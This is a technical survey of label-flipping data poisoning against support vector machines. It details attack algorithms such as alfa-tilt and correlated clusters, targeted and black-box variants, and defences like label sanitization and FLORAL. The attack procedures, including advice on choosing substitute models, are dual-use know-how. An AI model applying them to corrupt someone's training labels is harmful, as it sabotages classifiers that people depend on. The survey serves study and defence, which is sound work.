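alfa-cr (for "continuous relaxation") goes back to the original objective, which includes the new SVM's loss on the true labels. To get a slope to follow, the attacker lets each training label zᵢ take any value in an interval and moves all the labels in the direction that raises the objective fastest.

He therefore has to know how the trained SVM responds to a small change in one label. The method is the one that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used in 2012 for moving an injected point. For every margin support vector, zᵢf(xᵢ) = 1, and over the whole training set Σ zᵢαᵢ = 0. As long as no point changes category, reserve vectors keep α = 0, error vectors keep α = C, and only the margin support vectors' α and the constant b can adjust. If label zₘ changes by a small amount dzₘ, they must satisfy

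Σⱼ zᵢzⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) dαⱼ + zᵢ db = −zᵢ k(xᵢ, xₘ) αₘ dzₘ for each margin support vector i, and

Σⱼ zⱼ dαⱼ = −αₘ dzₘ,

where j also runs over the margin support vectors. (If i and m are the same point, the right-hand side of the first equation has an extra term, −f(xᵢ) dzₘ.) There are as many equations as unknowns, so the attacker can solve for the changes and work out the slope of his objective.

If point m is a reserve vector, αₘ is zero, so the right-hand sides of the formulas are zero and the SVM doesn't respond. The slope is therefore zero for exactly the points that the 2011 heuristic flips first. alfa-cr can flip them only after changes to other labels have turned them into support vectors. On the four points, it has to start by flipping −1 or 1, which is the less harmful choice.

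Changing a label from −1 to −0.9 makes the SVM's requirement on that point stricter, although −0.9 might look like "probably negative". The SVM avoids a loss on the point only if −0.9 f(x) is at least 1, so f(x) has to be −1.11 or lower instead of −1 or lower. If the label of the point at −1 changes this way, the retrained SVM is about 1.06x − 0.06, and the boundary moves from 0 to 0.05. Flipping that label to 1 moves the boundary in the opposite direction, to −1.5. The slope is accurate for small changes in a label, but a flip is a change of 2, so the slope can give even the wrong direction for its effect.

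The algorithm limits this problem by returning to discrete labels at regular intervals. Points change category as the labels move, so the attacker retrains the SVM after each small step, or updates the previous solution to save time. At each interval, the attacker fully flips the labels that have moved furthest, one more than the last time, and continues from there until L labels are flipped.

### alfa-tilt: turning the boundary

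alfa-tilt generates its candidates as the 2011 attack did, favouring reserve vectors and using a random SVM to keep the flips from cancelling. What Xiao and colleagues changed is the test for choosing among them. Instead of the error, the attacker measures the angle between w, the weights of the clean SVM, and w′, the weights after the attack. He can calculate it from kernel values alone, so the method works for curved boundaries as well.

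Earlier work by Nelson, Biggio and Laskov motivated the use of this angle by relating it to an SVM's robustness, assuming that the data are spread uniformly. The relation is exact for flat boundaries through the centre of a perfectly round cloud of data. Rotating the boundary by 90° changes the prediction for half the points, and rotating it by 180° changes it for all of them.

The printed formula seems to contain a slip. The paper tells the attacker to choose the labels that maximise

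⟨w′, w⟩ / (||w′|| ||w||),

which is the cosine of the angle. The cosine is largest, at 1, when the boundary hasn't rotated at all, so maximising it would select the candidate with the least tilt. In the four-point example, flipping −1 and 1 gives a cosine of 1 and no errors, while flipping −2 and 2 gives −1 and makes every prediction wrong. By the printed formula, the first pair is the better attack.

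The surrounding text describes rotating the boundary as much as possible, so the intention is clear enough. Demontis and colleagues, who include Biggio and Roli from the 2015 paper, also describe alfa-tilt as maximising the angle. The strong results in 2015 suggest that the implementation did too, but anyone who reimplements the attack from the formula should minimise the cosine.

Even with the right sign, the angle measures only the boundary's rotation and misses shifts. Flipping only the label of the point at −1 changes the decision function from x to 2x + 3. The boundary shifts and causes an error, but the angle is still zero.

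### Correlated clusters: growing a set of flips

The fourth attack is the most direct. It builds up sets of flips by trial and error, and trains an SVM for every trial:

1. Flip one randomly chosen label. Do this several times, to get several clusters of one flip each.
2. For each cluster, try out a random selection of further changes, about L of them. A change flips one more label or restores one that the cluster had flipped. Train an SVM on each result and count its mistakes on the original training labels.
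3. Make the change that gives the highest error in any cluster, and add the result as a new cluster.
4. If the new cluster has more than L flips, restore the label whose restoration leaves the most damage.
5. Try out changes to the new cluster, discard the worst cluster, and go back to step 3. After a fixed number of rounds, return the most damaging set found so far.

Xiao and colleagues say they use "correlated" loosely. The attacker judges each flip together with the flips already in the cluster. With the four points, adding the point 2 to a cluster that contains −2 raises the errors from two to four, while adding the point 1 to a cluster that contains −1 lowers them from one to zero. The search measures cancellation directly, whereas alfa-tilt only draws random boundaries in an attempt to avoid it.

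All those trials take a lot of computation. With a budget of 100 flips, correlated clusters trains about 100 SVMs per round and needs at least one round per flip, for a total of at least roughly 10,000 SVMs. alfa-cr also needs at least one step per flip, but it trains only one SVM per step, so its minimum is 100. alfa-tilt trains one SVM per random draw, and the attacker chooses the number of draws. alfa needed 5 to 10 rounds in the 2012 tests. The 2015 paper gives no running times, but it reports that correlated clusters took significantly longer than the others. Chang et al. (2023), who designed a faster label-flipping attack for tabular data called Falfa, complain that researchers have often overlooked the efficiency of these algorithms.

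### The 2015 tests

Xiao and colleagues again began with a straight and a parabolic boundary in two dimensions, but used 200 training points, so 20 flips were now 10% of the labels. They set C = 1 and γ = 0.5 and measured the error on 800 test points. Their random strategy kept the most damaging of ten random sets of flips, so it is somewhat harder to beat than ordinary noise.

| Test error (%) | Straight, linear SVM | Straight, RBF SVM | Parabolic, linear SVM | Parabolic, RBF SVM |
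|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 2.3 | 2.3 | 25.5 | 2.5 |
| Random, best of 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 25.8 | 5.9 |
| Nearest-first | 4.1 | 6.3 | 25.0 | 6.0 |
| Furthest-first | 4.9 | 2.4 | 26.8 | 2.9 |
| alfa | 4.9 | 10.4 | 27.5 | 14.6 |
| alfa-cr | 8.0 | 14.5 | 26.9 | 13.1 |
| alfa-tilt | 5.1 | 16.4 | 25.0 | 8.6 |
| Correlated clusters | 10.0 | 11.9 | 27.5 | 21.8 |

Correlated clusters caused the largest rise in error, from 2.5% to 21.75%, against the RBF SVM on the parabolic data. No attack was the strongest in every case. alfa-tilt did the most damage to the RBF SVM on the straight data, but it very slightly reduced the linear SVM's error on the parabolic data. A linear SVM cannot represent a parabolic boundary, so it already misclassified a quarter of the points before the attacks, and no attack raised its error much.

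The real data came from five datasets, with 500 points for training and 500 for testing. This time Xiao and colleagues tuned C and γ by cross-validation for each dataset, which removes the main doubt about the 2012 results. With 20% of the labels flipped, all four attacks raised the error to close to 50%, while furthest-first, nearest-first and random flipping barely reached 30%. Correlated clusters did best overall, and raised the RBF SVM's error to almost 50% on the dna and seismic datasets. On acoustic and ijcnn1, alfa and alfa-tilt did about as well with far less computation. An attacker with a large training set and ordinary hardware would probably start with one of those two.

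### Why far points work on linear SVMs

Furthest-first did rather well against linear SVMs on the real data but poorly against RBF SVMs. Much of this difference comes from the form of their decision functions.

In a linear SVM, w = Σ αᵢzᵢxᵢ, so a false label on a distant point adds a long vector to w. This vector affects the prediction for every input, however far the input is from the mislabelled point. The point also has a large hinge loss under the old boundary, so moving the boundary towards it during retraining can reduce the loss substantially.

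In an RBF SVM, a training point contributes αᵢzᵢ exp(−γ||x − xᵢ||²) to the prediction at x, which shrinks quickly with distance. With γ = 0.5, a false label has 61% of its full effect at a distance of 1 and about 1% at a distance of 3, so a flip deep inside one class has little effect on the boundary. The points with the largest |f(x)| also tend to lie where their own class is dense, because far from all the training data the RBF terms approach zero and f(x) returns to the constant b. C caps the weight a false label can have, so the correctly labelled neighbours of these points outweigh it.

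The 2012 results don't fit this account very well. Furthest-first flipping beat random flipping against the RBF SVM in all 30 of that year's comparisons, and on the straight toy data it raised the error to 26.5%, compared with 2.4% in 2015. The 2012 test flipped twice the share of labels and had half as many points to offset them, which may explain part of the gap. The 2015 SVMs were tuned, so they are closer to what a defender would use.

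### Bounded kernels did not help

Work in robust statistics had suggested that an SVM with a bounded kernel would be safer because, under some further conditions, a small contamination of the training data can have only a limited influence on the trained SVM. A kernel is bounded if its values cannot exceed some limit, as with the RBF kernel, which never exceeds 1. The linear kernel xᵀz is unbounded because it can grow without limit as the inputs grow.

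The 2015 toy results show the opposite. On the straight data, where both kernels started from the same error, all four attacks did more harm to the RBF SVM than to the linear one. Xiao and colleagues explain that a bounded kernel protects against an attacker who can give a training point any feature values. Such an attacker could place a point far from the rest, where it would have enormous leverage over a linear SVM. A label flipper can't move the points, so the bound doesn't restrict him, and flipped labels can bend the RBF SVM's curved boundary.

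They say that their result "somehow contradicts" the earlier recommendation, but the theory and the experiment can both be right. A limited influence can still be large, and a guarantee for small contaminations need not cover flipping a tenth of the labels. The evidence that RBF SVMs are worse is also thin, since it rests on the two-dimensional data and the untuned SVMs of 2012. On the five real datasets, the attacks behaved similarly with both kernels. The safer conclusion is that a defender shouldn't count on an RBF kernel for protection against label flips. Switching to a linear kernel isn't much of a defence either, since on the parabolic data the linear SVM made more errors without any attack than the RBF SVM did under the worst attack.

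### How far the results reach

Both papers assume an attacker with full knowledge, and Xiao and colleagues left attackers who know less to future work.

The attacker can also flip any label at the same cost. The 2012 formulation allows a separate cost for each label, but the experiments set every cost to 1. In the spam-filter example, an attacker with one account can mislabel only the messages in his own mailbox, so he may be unable to make the flips that alfa selects. Obvious mistakes might also be riskier for him than subtle ones if someone checks the labels.

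None of the training sets had more than 500 points. The share of labels that alfa had to flip against RBF SVMs was still rising at 300 points, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for a filter trained on a hundred thousand messages.

No one has proved that any of the four attacks finds the worst flips, or comes within a known distance of them. The 2012 paper calls alfa's flips "near-optimal", but the group's only attempt to compute the true optimum was the search it abandoned after a month. An exhaustive search would have been feasible on a smaller problem, since 20 training points and 3 flips give only 1,140 sets to check, but neither paper reports comparing its attacks with the optimum in this way. The 2015 table shows that alfa can fall well short of the optimum. On the parabolic data, correlated clusters did more than 1.5 times as much damage to the same RBF SVM with the same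 number of flips.

The reported errors are therefore lower limits on the harm the flips can do. That is enough to show that SVMs are vulnerable, but it makes the attacks less reliable for testing defences, as Bal and colleagues did with alfa-tilt in 2025. A defence that withstands alfa-tilt may still fail against flips that alfa-tilt didn't find.

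## Attacks with a single target or limited knowledge

Alfa and its successors were designed for an attacker who knows everything about the SVM and wants it to make as many errors as possible. A real attacker may not know what kind of model the defender will train, and may care about only one decision, such as the one on his own loan application. Researchers have mostly studied these two situations separately.

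### Choosing flips against a substitute

*Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* (Zhao, An and colleagues, 2017) considers an attacker who has the training data but doesn't know the type of model. The attacker therefore chooses which labels to flip using a surrogate model. Others had already shown that evasion attacks transfer between models in this way, but Zhao and colleagues believed they were the first to test whether poisoning attacks do too.

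The attacker starts from a classifier, with weights w*, that he would like the victim to learn. To get certain spam through, he trains this classifier on those messages with the labels he prefers. To raise the overall error, he trains it on the whole training set with every label reversed. He then looks for at most L label flips that bring the substitute classifier's weights w as close as possible to w* in direction, by maximising the cosine of the angle between them.

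Training a linear SVM on reversed labels turns its weight vector w into −w, so the second version has nearly the same aim as alfa-tilt. But Zhao and colleagues include the constant b in the weight vector, so shifting the boundary without rotating it changes their cosine but not alfa-tilt's angle.

The search method is projected gradient ascent:

1. Give each training point a random flip indicator between 0 and 1.
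2. Flip the labels with the largest indicators, up to the budget, and train the substitute on the result.
3. Calculate how the cosine would change with each indicator, and move the indicators in the direction that raises it.
4. Pull the indicators back into the range from 0 to 1, with a total no larger than the budget. Return to step 2 until they settle.

Step 3 estimates the effect of changing a label by treating the dual variables as fixed. In a linear SVM, w = Σ αᵢzᵢxᵢ, so under this assumption w changes by αᵢxᵢ per unit of change in label zᵢ. The dual variables actually change with the label too, and alfa-cr accounts for this, so the estimate in step 3 takes less computation but is less accurate. As in alfa-cr, the slope for a reserve vector is zero, which is a weakness. The random start can still flip reserve vectors, and Zhao and colleagues ran the search 50 times and kept the best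 result.

Against a linear SVM, this attack did more damage than alfa or random flips. On W8a, a dataset of 10,000 points with 300 features, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the SVM's accuracy from 90% to 30%. The method also scaled better because it trains only one linear classifier per round.

### How well the damage transferred

For the transfer test, Zhao and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in three datasets: Australian, with 690 points, Spambase, with 4,601, and Skin, with 5,000. They computed the flips against five substitutes and tried each set on eight kinds of victim. These are the accuracies of the two SVMs of most interest here, with the datasets in that order:

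| Flips chosen against | Accuracy of linear SVM (%) | Accuracy of RBF SVM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 40 / 45 / 56 | 49 / 55 / 58 |
| Logistic regression | 55 / 54 / 57 | 49 / 67 / 78 |
| Least-squares SVM | 53 / 53 / 46 | 64 / 66 / 46 |
| Polynomial-kernel SVM | 67 / 74 / 90 | 52 / 74 / 77 |
| RBF SVM | 82 / 83 / 94 | 55 / 54 / 38 |

Label flips chosen against one linear model worked well against the other linear models and also did considerable harm to the RBF SVM. Flips chosen against the RBF SVM mostly failed against the linear models. On the Skin data, the flips that reduced the RBF SVM to 38% left the linear SVM at 94%. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model should therefore use a linear substitute to choose the flips.

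A likely reason is that an RBF SVM can bend its boundary around a local group of false labels, so an attack on it can succeed by creating such groups. A linear SVM has a single straight boundary, which scattered local groups may pull in different directions. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) also identify the complexity of the attacker's substitute model and the inherent vulnerability of the victim model as the two main factors in transfer, for both evasion and poisoning.

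Knowing which model the victim used did not always make the attack stronger. On the Skin data, flips chosen against a least-squares SVM (which replaces the hinge loss with a squared loss) harmed the ordinary linear SVM more than flips chosen against the linear SVM itself. The search against the linear SVM had therefore not found the most harmful flips.

Zhao and colleagues don't list the victims' accuracies before the attack alongside those after it, so the size of the damage is uncertain. They also appear to have scored the victims on the training points, using the original labels. This probably explains why the nearest-neighbour classifier scored 69–71% in 14 of 15 cases, whatever the substitute. MATLAB's default version gives each input the label of its single nearest training point. Each training point is its own nearest neighbour, so the classifier repeats all the false labels and is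 right about the other 70%, which is no evidence that the attack transferred.

This attacker still needs the whole training set. Goldblum and colleagues listed attacks with limited knowledge of the data as an open problem in 2020. *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers* (Vasu, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2021) also assumes access to the whole training set, but uses decision trees to narrow the search. The attacker fits a set of trees and computes the gradient of the loss at each training point. He mostly keeps points with small gradients, which the trees already fit well, and adds a random sample of the rest. He then flips the labels of random subsets of these candidates, retrains a classifier each time and keeps the most damaging subset. This attack favors well-fitted points much as the 2011 attack favored reserve vectors, though the attacker has never seen the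 victim's SVM.

### One target and any linear classifier

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who wants one test input assigned to a chosen class. The attacker knows only that the victim will use a linear classifier, not which loss function or training procedure. Their tool, ROBUSTRANGE, estimates the minimum number of labels the attacker would have to flip.

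They define the dataset's robustness to such an attack as the smallest number of flips for which some linear classifier fits every label in the altered dataset and gives the target the desired class. For any linear classifier that gives the target that class, the labels to flip are those of the training points it gets wrong. Robustness is therefore the smallest number of training errors that any such classifier can make.

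The definition does not specify which classifier training will return. In the four-point example, suppose the attacker wants an input at −1.7 classified as positive. The rule "positive above −1.8" does this and gets only the training point −1 wrong, so the robustness is 1. But flipping the label of −1 moves the SVM's boundary only to −1.5, so −1.7 is still classified as negative.

This robustness can also be higher than the number of flips an attacker needs. If the target is −3, every linear rule that classifies it as positive gets at least two training points wrong, so the robustness is 2. Yet flipping −2 alone is enough to make the SVM classify everything as positive. The definition excludes this attack because the SVM doesn't fit the altered labels perfectly. Robustness is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the flips needed against a trained SVM.

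### Why the number is hard to find

Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether the robustness is below a given threshold is NP-complete. Checking a proposed answer is easy, because it only requires counting the errors of a given linear rule. To show that finding the answer is hard, they turn a known hard problem, vertex cover, into a question about label flips. A vertex cover of a network is a set of its points (vertices) that includes at least one end of every connecting line (edge).

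A triangle has three vertices and three edges, and its smallest vertex cover has two vertices. The proof turns it into a dataset with four features:

| Stands for | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | − |
| Vertex 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | − |
| Vertex 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | − |
| Edge 1–2 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | + |
| Edge 2–3 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | + |
| Edge 1–3 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | + |
| Target | (0, 0, 0, 1) | − wanted |

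Suppose first that the classifier has no constant, so f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄. The target is negative only if w₄ is negative. Edge 1–2 stays positive only if w₁ + w₂ + w₄ is at least zero, so w₁ or w₂ must be positive. A positive w₁ makes vertex 1 positive, so the attacker has to flip its label, and the same is true of w₂ and vertex 2. Every edge therefore requires a flip at one of its ends.

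Flipping the label of one of an edge's endpoints is at least as effective as flipping the edge's own label, because it takes no more flips and may cover other edges too. The minimum number of flips is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover, which is two. Flipping the labels of vertices 1 and 2 works, with weights (3, 3, −1, −1). A fast method for finding the robustness of any dataset would also solve vertex cover for any network, and no one knows a fast method for that.

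The printed proof has a gap, because Gupta and colleagues allow the classifier a constant b. The rule x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2 gives all six training points their original labels and classifies the target as negative, so the attacker needs no flips. One can repair the proof by adding as many positively labelled points at the origin as there are vertices. If any of them keeps its label, b cannot be negative, and the original argument holds. Flipping all of them would take more flips than flipping a smallest vertex cover.

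The theorem concerns whether a linear rule exists. It doesn't determine how hard it is to find the fewest label flips needed to attack an SVM whose training procedure the attacker knows.

### Bounding it from both sides

For a small dataset, a solver can find the robustness exactly. Let y_t be the class the attacker wants for the target x_t, and let δᵢ be 1 if he flips label i and 0 if he doesn't. The task is to

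minimise Σ δᵢ over w, b and δ, subject to

- y_t(wᵀx_t + b) ≥ ε,
- yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b) + Mδᵢ ≥ ε for every i, and
- yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b) − M(1 − δᵢ) ≤ −ε for every i.

Here ε is a tiny positive number and M is a large one, set to 1,000 in the experiments. If δᵢ = 0, the second condition puts point i on the side of its original label, and M makes the third condition so loose that it has no effect. If δᵢ = 1, the third condition puts the point on the other side, and the second has no effect. The problem is a mixed-integer linear program, since the weights can take any value but the δᵢ can only be 0 or 1. The time needed to solve it can grow exponentially with the number of points.

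ROBUSTRANGE therefore randomly splits a large training set into parts, solves the program for each part and adds the results. The total is a lower bound because the best rule for the whole dataset makes at least as many errors on each part as the best rule for that part alone.

But the bound can be very loose, because each part may use a different rule. In the four-point example with the target at −3, the robustness is 2. If the split pairs −2 with 2 and −1 with 1, each part needs one flip, so the bound equals the robustness. If it puts the two negative points in one part and the two positive points in the other, a separate rule can fit each part without any flips, so the bound is 0.

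To find the upper bound, ROBUSTRANGE adds copies of the target, labelled with the desired class, to the training set and trains a linear classifier. It adds one more copy than there are original points, to push the classifier towards the desired class. If the classifier assigns the target to that class, the number of original points it misclassifies is an upper bound on the robustness. ROBUSTRANGE trains ten such classifiers and keeps the lowest count. The attacker doesn't need to add the copies to the victim's data, because ROBUSTRANGE uses them only to calculate the bound.

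### Results on 15 datasets

Gupta and colleagues computed both bounds for every test input. They also flipped the labels that gave the upper bound, retrained a classifier and checked whether the target got the desired class. Several datasets consist of texts, which they represented either by a bag of words, which ignores word order, or by the output of BERT, a language model. All figures are averages over the targets:

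| Dataset | Features | Training points | Upper bound | Share of labels (%) | Desired class after retraining (%) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 16 | 1,335 | 38.16 | 2.9 | 55 | 0.68 |
| Digits | 16 | 1,404 | 10.79 | 0.8 | 17 | 0.03 |
| SST, words | 300 | 6,920 | 1,758 | 25.4 | 99 | 0.96 |
| SST, BERT | 768 | 6,920 | 1,142 | 16.5 | 97 | 0.00 |
| Emo, words | 300 | 9,025 | 1,559 | 17.3 | 99 | 0.00 |
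| Speech, words | 300 | 9,632 | 1,072 | 11.1 | 61 | 0.49 |
| Speech, BERT | 768 | 9,632 | 891 | 9.3 | 54 | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 10,800 | 1,390 | 12.9 | 98 | 0.01 |
| Loan | 18 | 11,200 | 3,548 | 31.7 | 93 | 111.21 |
| Emo, BERT | 768 | 11,678 | 2,153 | 18.4 | 97 | 560.45 |
| Essays, words | 300 | 11,678 | 496 | 4.2 | 21 | 0.00 |
| Essays, BERT | 768 | 11,678 | 351 | 3.0 | 22 | 0.00 |
| Tweet, words | 300 | 18,000 | 4,256 | 23.6 | 100 | 7.70 |
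| Tweet, BERT | 768 | 18,000 | 3,795 | 21.1 | 99 | 0.32 |
| Census Income | 41 | 80,136 | 2,542 | 3.2 | 33 | 87.19 |

The flips usually failed where the upper bound was small. On Digits, flipping about 11 of 1,404 labels was enough for some linear classifier to give the target the desired class, but retraining produced such a classifier for only 17% of targets. On Census Income, it did so for 33%. The success rate was at most 55% in every dataset where the upper bound was below 5% of the labels, and at least 93% where it was above 12%.

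The four points suggest why. If the classes are far apart, many boundaries fit the altered labels, and training may choose one that leaves the target on the wrong side, as with −1.7. In a dataset like Tweet, the classes overlap heavily. After the attacker flips every label that disagrees with their rule, thousands of points fit the rule perfectly, and many of them are probably close to its boundary. That leaves few other boundaries for training to choose.

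The large upper bounds have a different problem, because they include points that a linear classifier would get wrong anyway. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) reports the ordinary test errors of logistic regression on eight of these text datasets, with the same numbers of training points. Without any attack, logistic regression got 30% of the tweets wrong using bags of words, and the upper bound was 23.6% of the labels. For the essays, the error was 3% and the upper bound 4.2%. The error and the upper bound were within seven percentage points of each other on all eight datasets, and within two on five of them. So most of the flips in the upper bound probably just make the data fit a straight boundary, and a real attacker might not need them.

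This makes the upper bound a poor measure of safety. Gupta and colleagues tried cleaning the training labels first, by comparing each point with its nearest neighbours. The average upper bound rose in only 2 of the 15 datasets and fell in the other 13. The researchers suggest that their measure may not match the nearest-neighbour structure of the data. But cleaning may also have removed labels that no linear rule could fit, which would lower the upper bound without making an attack easier.

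Of the 15 average lower bounds, 11 are below one flip. With d features, a linear classifier can fit any labels on up to d + 1 points if the points are affinely independent. If ROBUSTRANGE splits the SST data into 20 parts, each has 346 points, and a classifier with BERT's 768 features can fit all of them and the target without any flips. Fewer, larger parts would give better bounds but take much longer to solve. The 560 for Emo with BERT features doesn't fit this explanation. The table may contain an error, since it lists 9,025 training points for Emo in one row and 11,678 in the other.

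On Census Income, the lower bound was zero for most targets but above 500 for 5% of them, which an average doesn't show. For those 5%, no linear classifier can fit the altered labels and give the attacker's desired class after 500 or fewer flips. This doesn't guarantee that an SVM would resist 500 flips, because an SVM can change its prediction without fitting every label.

### What knowledge of the model adds

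Yang and colleagues' method, IP-Relabel, takes a trained model and looks for a small set of training labels that, if flipped, would reverse one of its predictions. They designed it mainly to help people contest decisions. In one test, they deliberately mislabelled 1,000 of the 9,632 training texts for a hate-speech classifier, which then flagged the sentence "We will never forget their heroism" as hate speech. IP-Relabel traced this to one training text, "TRUTH NO LIE", that had been falsely labelled as hate speech, and correcting that label reversed the decision. An attacker could use the same method to find which labels to falsify.

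IP-Relabel avoids retraining by using influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the training data would change the model. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective and L the loss. If someone relabels a set S of the n training points, the weights change by approximately

Δw ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ Σ [∇L(xᵢ, new label) − ∇L(xᵢ, old label)],

where the sum runs over S. (The paper omits the minus sign.) Multiplying Δw by the gradient of the predicted probability at the target gives the estimated change in the prediction. IP-Relabel calculates this for each training point separately, sorts the points by their effect and adds up the effects until the prediction crosses the threshold. This takes less than a third of a second per target, but it ignores the way flips can reinforce or cancel each other.

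The formula requires a loss with a second derivative, which the hinge loss lacks where y f(x) = 1. Yang and colleagues therefore tested logistic regression, so their results are only indirect evidence about SVMs.

"Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction" states in its abstract that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points can always flip a prediction, but its results are weaker. On the loan data, its algorithm, IP-Relabel, found a set of points to relabel for 61% of targets, and retraining with the new labels reversed the prediction for 49% of all targets. On the tweets represented as bags of words, it found a set for every target, and retraining reversed the prediction for 75%. Across the datasets, retraining reversed the prediction for between 51% and 87% of the sets found.

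Changing a prediction takes far fewer points by relabelling than by deletion, which *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) had studied earlier. On the loan data, Yang and colleagues' method selected an average of 67 points to relabel, while the better of two deletion methods selected 440. Even some predictions that the model made with high confidence depended on only a few labels.

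Gupta and colleagues compared the two tools on 15 datasets. ROBUSTRANGE had the higher success rate on 13 of them, but often flipped many more labels. On the tweets with bags of words, IP-Relabel used an average of 216 flips when it found a set and got the desired class for 54% of targets, while ROBUSTRANGE used an average of 4,256 and succeeded for all of them. On Census Income, IP-Relabel found a set for only 19% of targets and succeeded for 7%, while ROBUSTRANGE succeeded for 33%. Gupta and colleagues also report that ROBUSTRANGE needed fewer flips on average on 8 datasets, but for those averages they count the entire training set whenever IP-Relabel finds nothing. On the loan data, this raises IP-Relabel's average from 42 flips to 10,069.

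If C is small enough, the effects of individual label flips on a trained SVM's prediction add up, as *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* proves. Flipping the most influential labels first therefore reverses the prediction with the fewest possible flips.

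## Training against label flips: FLORAL and the earlier defences

LN-SVM discounts every pair of labels by the same factor, whichever labels the attacker has flipped. Most later defences are designed to detect false labels by comparing each training point with the points around it. The defender can then correct a suspicious label, remove the point or give it less weight.

FLORAL, a method by Bal and colleagues, flips labels during training so that the SVM learns to rely less on any single label. This is a form of adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the model while training it. Adversarial training is a standard defence against evasion, and Bal and colleagues believe they were the first to design a version for label poisoning.

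### Correcting, removing or discounting suspicious labels

A negative label on a point surrounded by positive ones is probably false. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) bases a defence on this idea. The defence finds the most common label among each training point's nearest neighbours. If the share of neighbours with that label reaches a threshold, it assigns that label to the point, regardless of the point's original label.

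They tested relabelling against their own attack, LFA, on linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss. LFA tries flipping each label in turn, retraining every time, and keeps the flip that does the most damage. It then repeats the process with the remaining labels. Choosing 20 flips among 100 points this way requires training the classifier 1,810 times. The flips multiplied the error by 2.8 on breast-cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten digits and 4.5 on spam. Relabelling brought the error back to about its original level on the cancer and spam data, and slightly above it on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling raised the error a little, probably because it also changed some true labels.

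Paudice and colleagues gave the defender in this test a great advantage: 100 validation points with trusted labels, for choosing the number of neighbours. The training set also had 100 points, so the defender could have ignored the poisoned data and trained on the trusted points instead.

Relabelling can also spread a false label. In the four-point example, suppose the attacker flips −2 and the defender gives every point the label of its single nearest neighbour. The point −2 gets its negative label back from −1, but −1 gets the false label from −2. The SVM then makes one error instead of two. If the attacker flips both −2 and −1, each point's nearest neighbour has the same false label, so relabelling changes nothing. Using more neighbours would protect against isolated flips, but a large enough cluster of false labels would still outvote the true ones. Paudice and colleagues left coordinated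 attack points to future work.

Curie, a filter that Laishram and Phoha introduced in 2016, has a similar weakness. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2020) describes Curie as first clustering the points by their features, then treating the label as an extra coordinate and looking for points far from the rest of their cluster. This can expose a lone false label, but if most labels in a cluster are false, the filter picks out the true ones instead. Bal and colleagues also object that removing a point throws away its features, which may be useful, and that distances become less informative when there are many features.

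Weerasinghe and colleagues' own defence, K-LID, keeps all the training points but gives some less weight. The weights are based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance roughly doubles the number of neighbours if the data lie along a curve, and roughly quadruples it if they lie on a surface. K-LID measures these distances in the larger space that the kernel creates. The defender then estimates how much more likely a point's LID value is among clean points than among attacked ones, and uses this ratio as a weight βᵢ. In the dual problem, βᵢ lowers the limit on αᵢ from C to Cβᵢ, so a point with βᵢ = 0.1 has a tenth of the usual maximum influence. Weerasinghe and colleagues report that K-LID reduced error rates by 10% on average. The method needs a good estimate of what attacked points look like, which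 is difficult to get if the attacker changes strategy.

### Limiting the largest weight

The infinity-norm SVM, which Demontis and colleagues proposed in 2017, doesn't try to identify false labels. It uses the decision function g(x) = Σ αᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b, in which the weights αᵢ can be positive or negative, and minimises

max |αᵢ| + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢg(xᵢ)).

The penalty depends only on the largest weight, so once one point has a weight of 2, all the others can have weights of up to 2 without increasing the penalty. The SVM therefore tends to spread its weights over more points, which should make a single false label matter less, as with LN-SVM. The training problem is a linear program, and it works even with similarity functions that aren't valid kernels for an ordinary SVM.

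Demontis and colleagues justify this penalty with a theorem about small changes to the inputs. Under mild assumptions, training with a penalty on the weights is equivalent to training against the worst input changes within a limit. When the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, the matching penalty is the infinity norm. They argue that a few label flips are a sparse disturbance of the same type, but this is only an analogy, because the theorem assumes that the labels are correct.

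In their two-dimensional example, flipping 18 of 60 labels raised the ordinary SVM's error to 60%, LN-SVM's to 48% and the least-squares SVM's to 38%. The infinity-norm SVM's error rose from 3% to only 15%. However, the researchers set C to 1 for the ordinary SVM and LN-SVM, and to 0.01 for the other two. These values aren't directly comparable because the penalties differ, but the infinity-norm and least-squares SVMs also did best at low C on six real datasets. Some of their advantage may therefore come from penalising training errors less.

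The four points support this suspicion. With a linear kernel, w = Σ αᵢxᵢ, so the smallest possible value of max |αᵢ| for a given w is |w|/6. At C = 10, this penalty is too weak to change the result, so the infinity-norm SVM learns exactly the same function as the ordinary SVM, both on the clean labels and after each of the four attacks in the original table.

The infinity-norm SVM also had the highest accuracy under alfa-tilt when classifying about 17,000 PDF files as malicious or harmless from their JavaScript calls. That makes it one of the more promising earlier defences, but Bal and colleagues didn't compare FLORAL with it.

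### One round of FLORAL

FLORAL trains a kernel SVM through the dual problem. It goes through these steps many times:

1. Rank the training points by their dual variables α, and take the B points with the largest.
2. Pick m of these B points at random and flip their labels. All other points keep the labels they have in the training data. Call the resulting labels ỹ.
3. Compute the gradient of the dual objective for these labels, Q̃α − 1, where Q̃ᵢⱼ = ỹᵢỹⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), and take a small step against it. With step size η, this gives z = α − η(Q̃α − 1).
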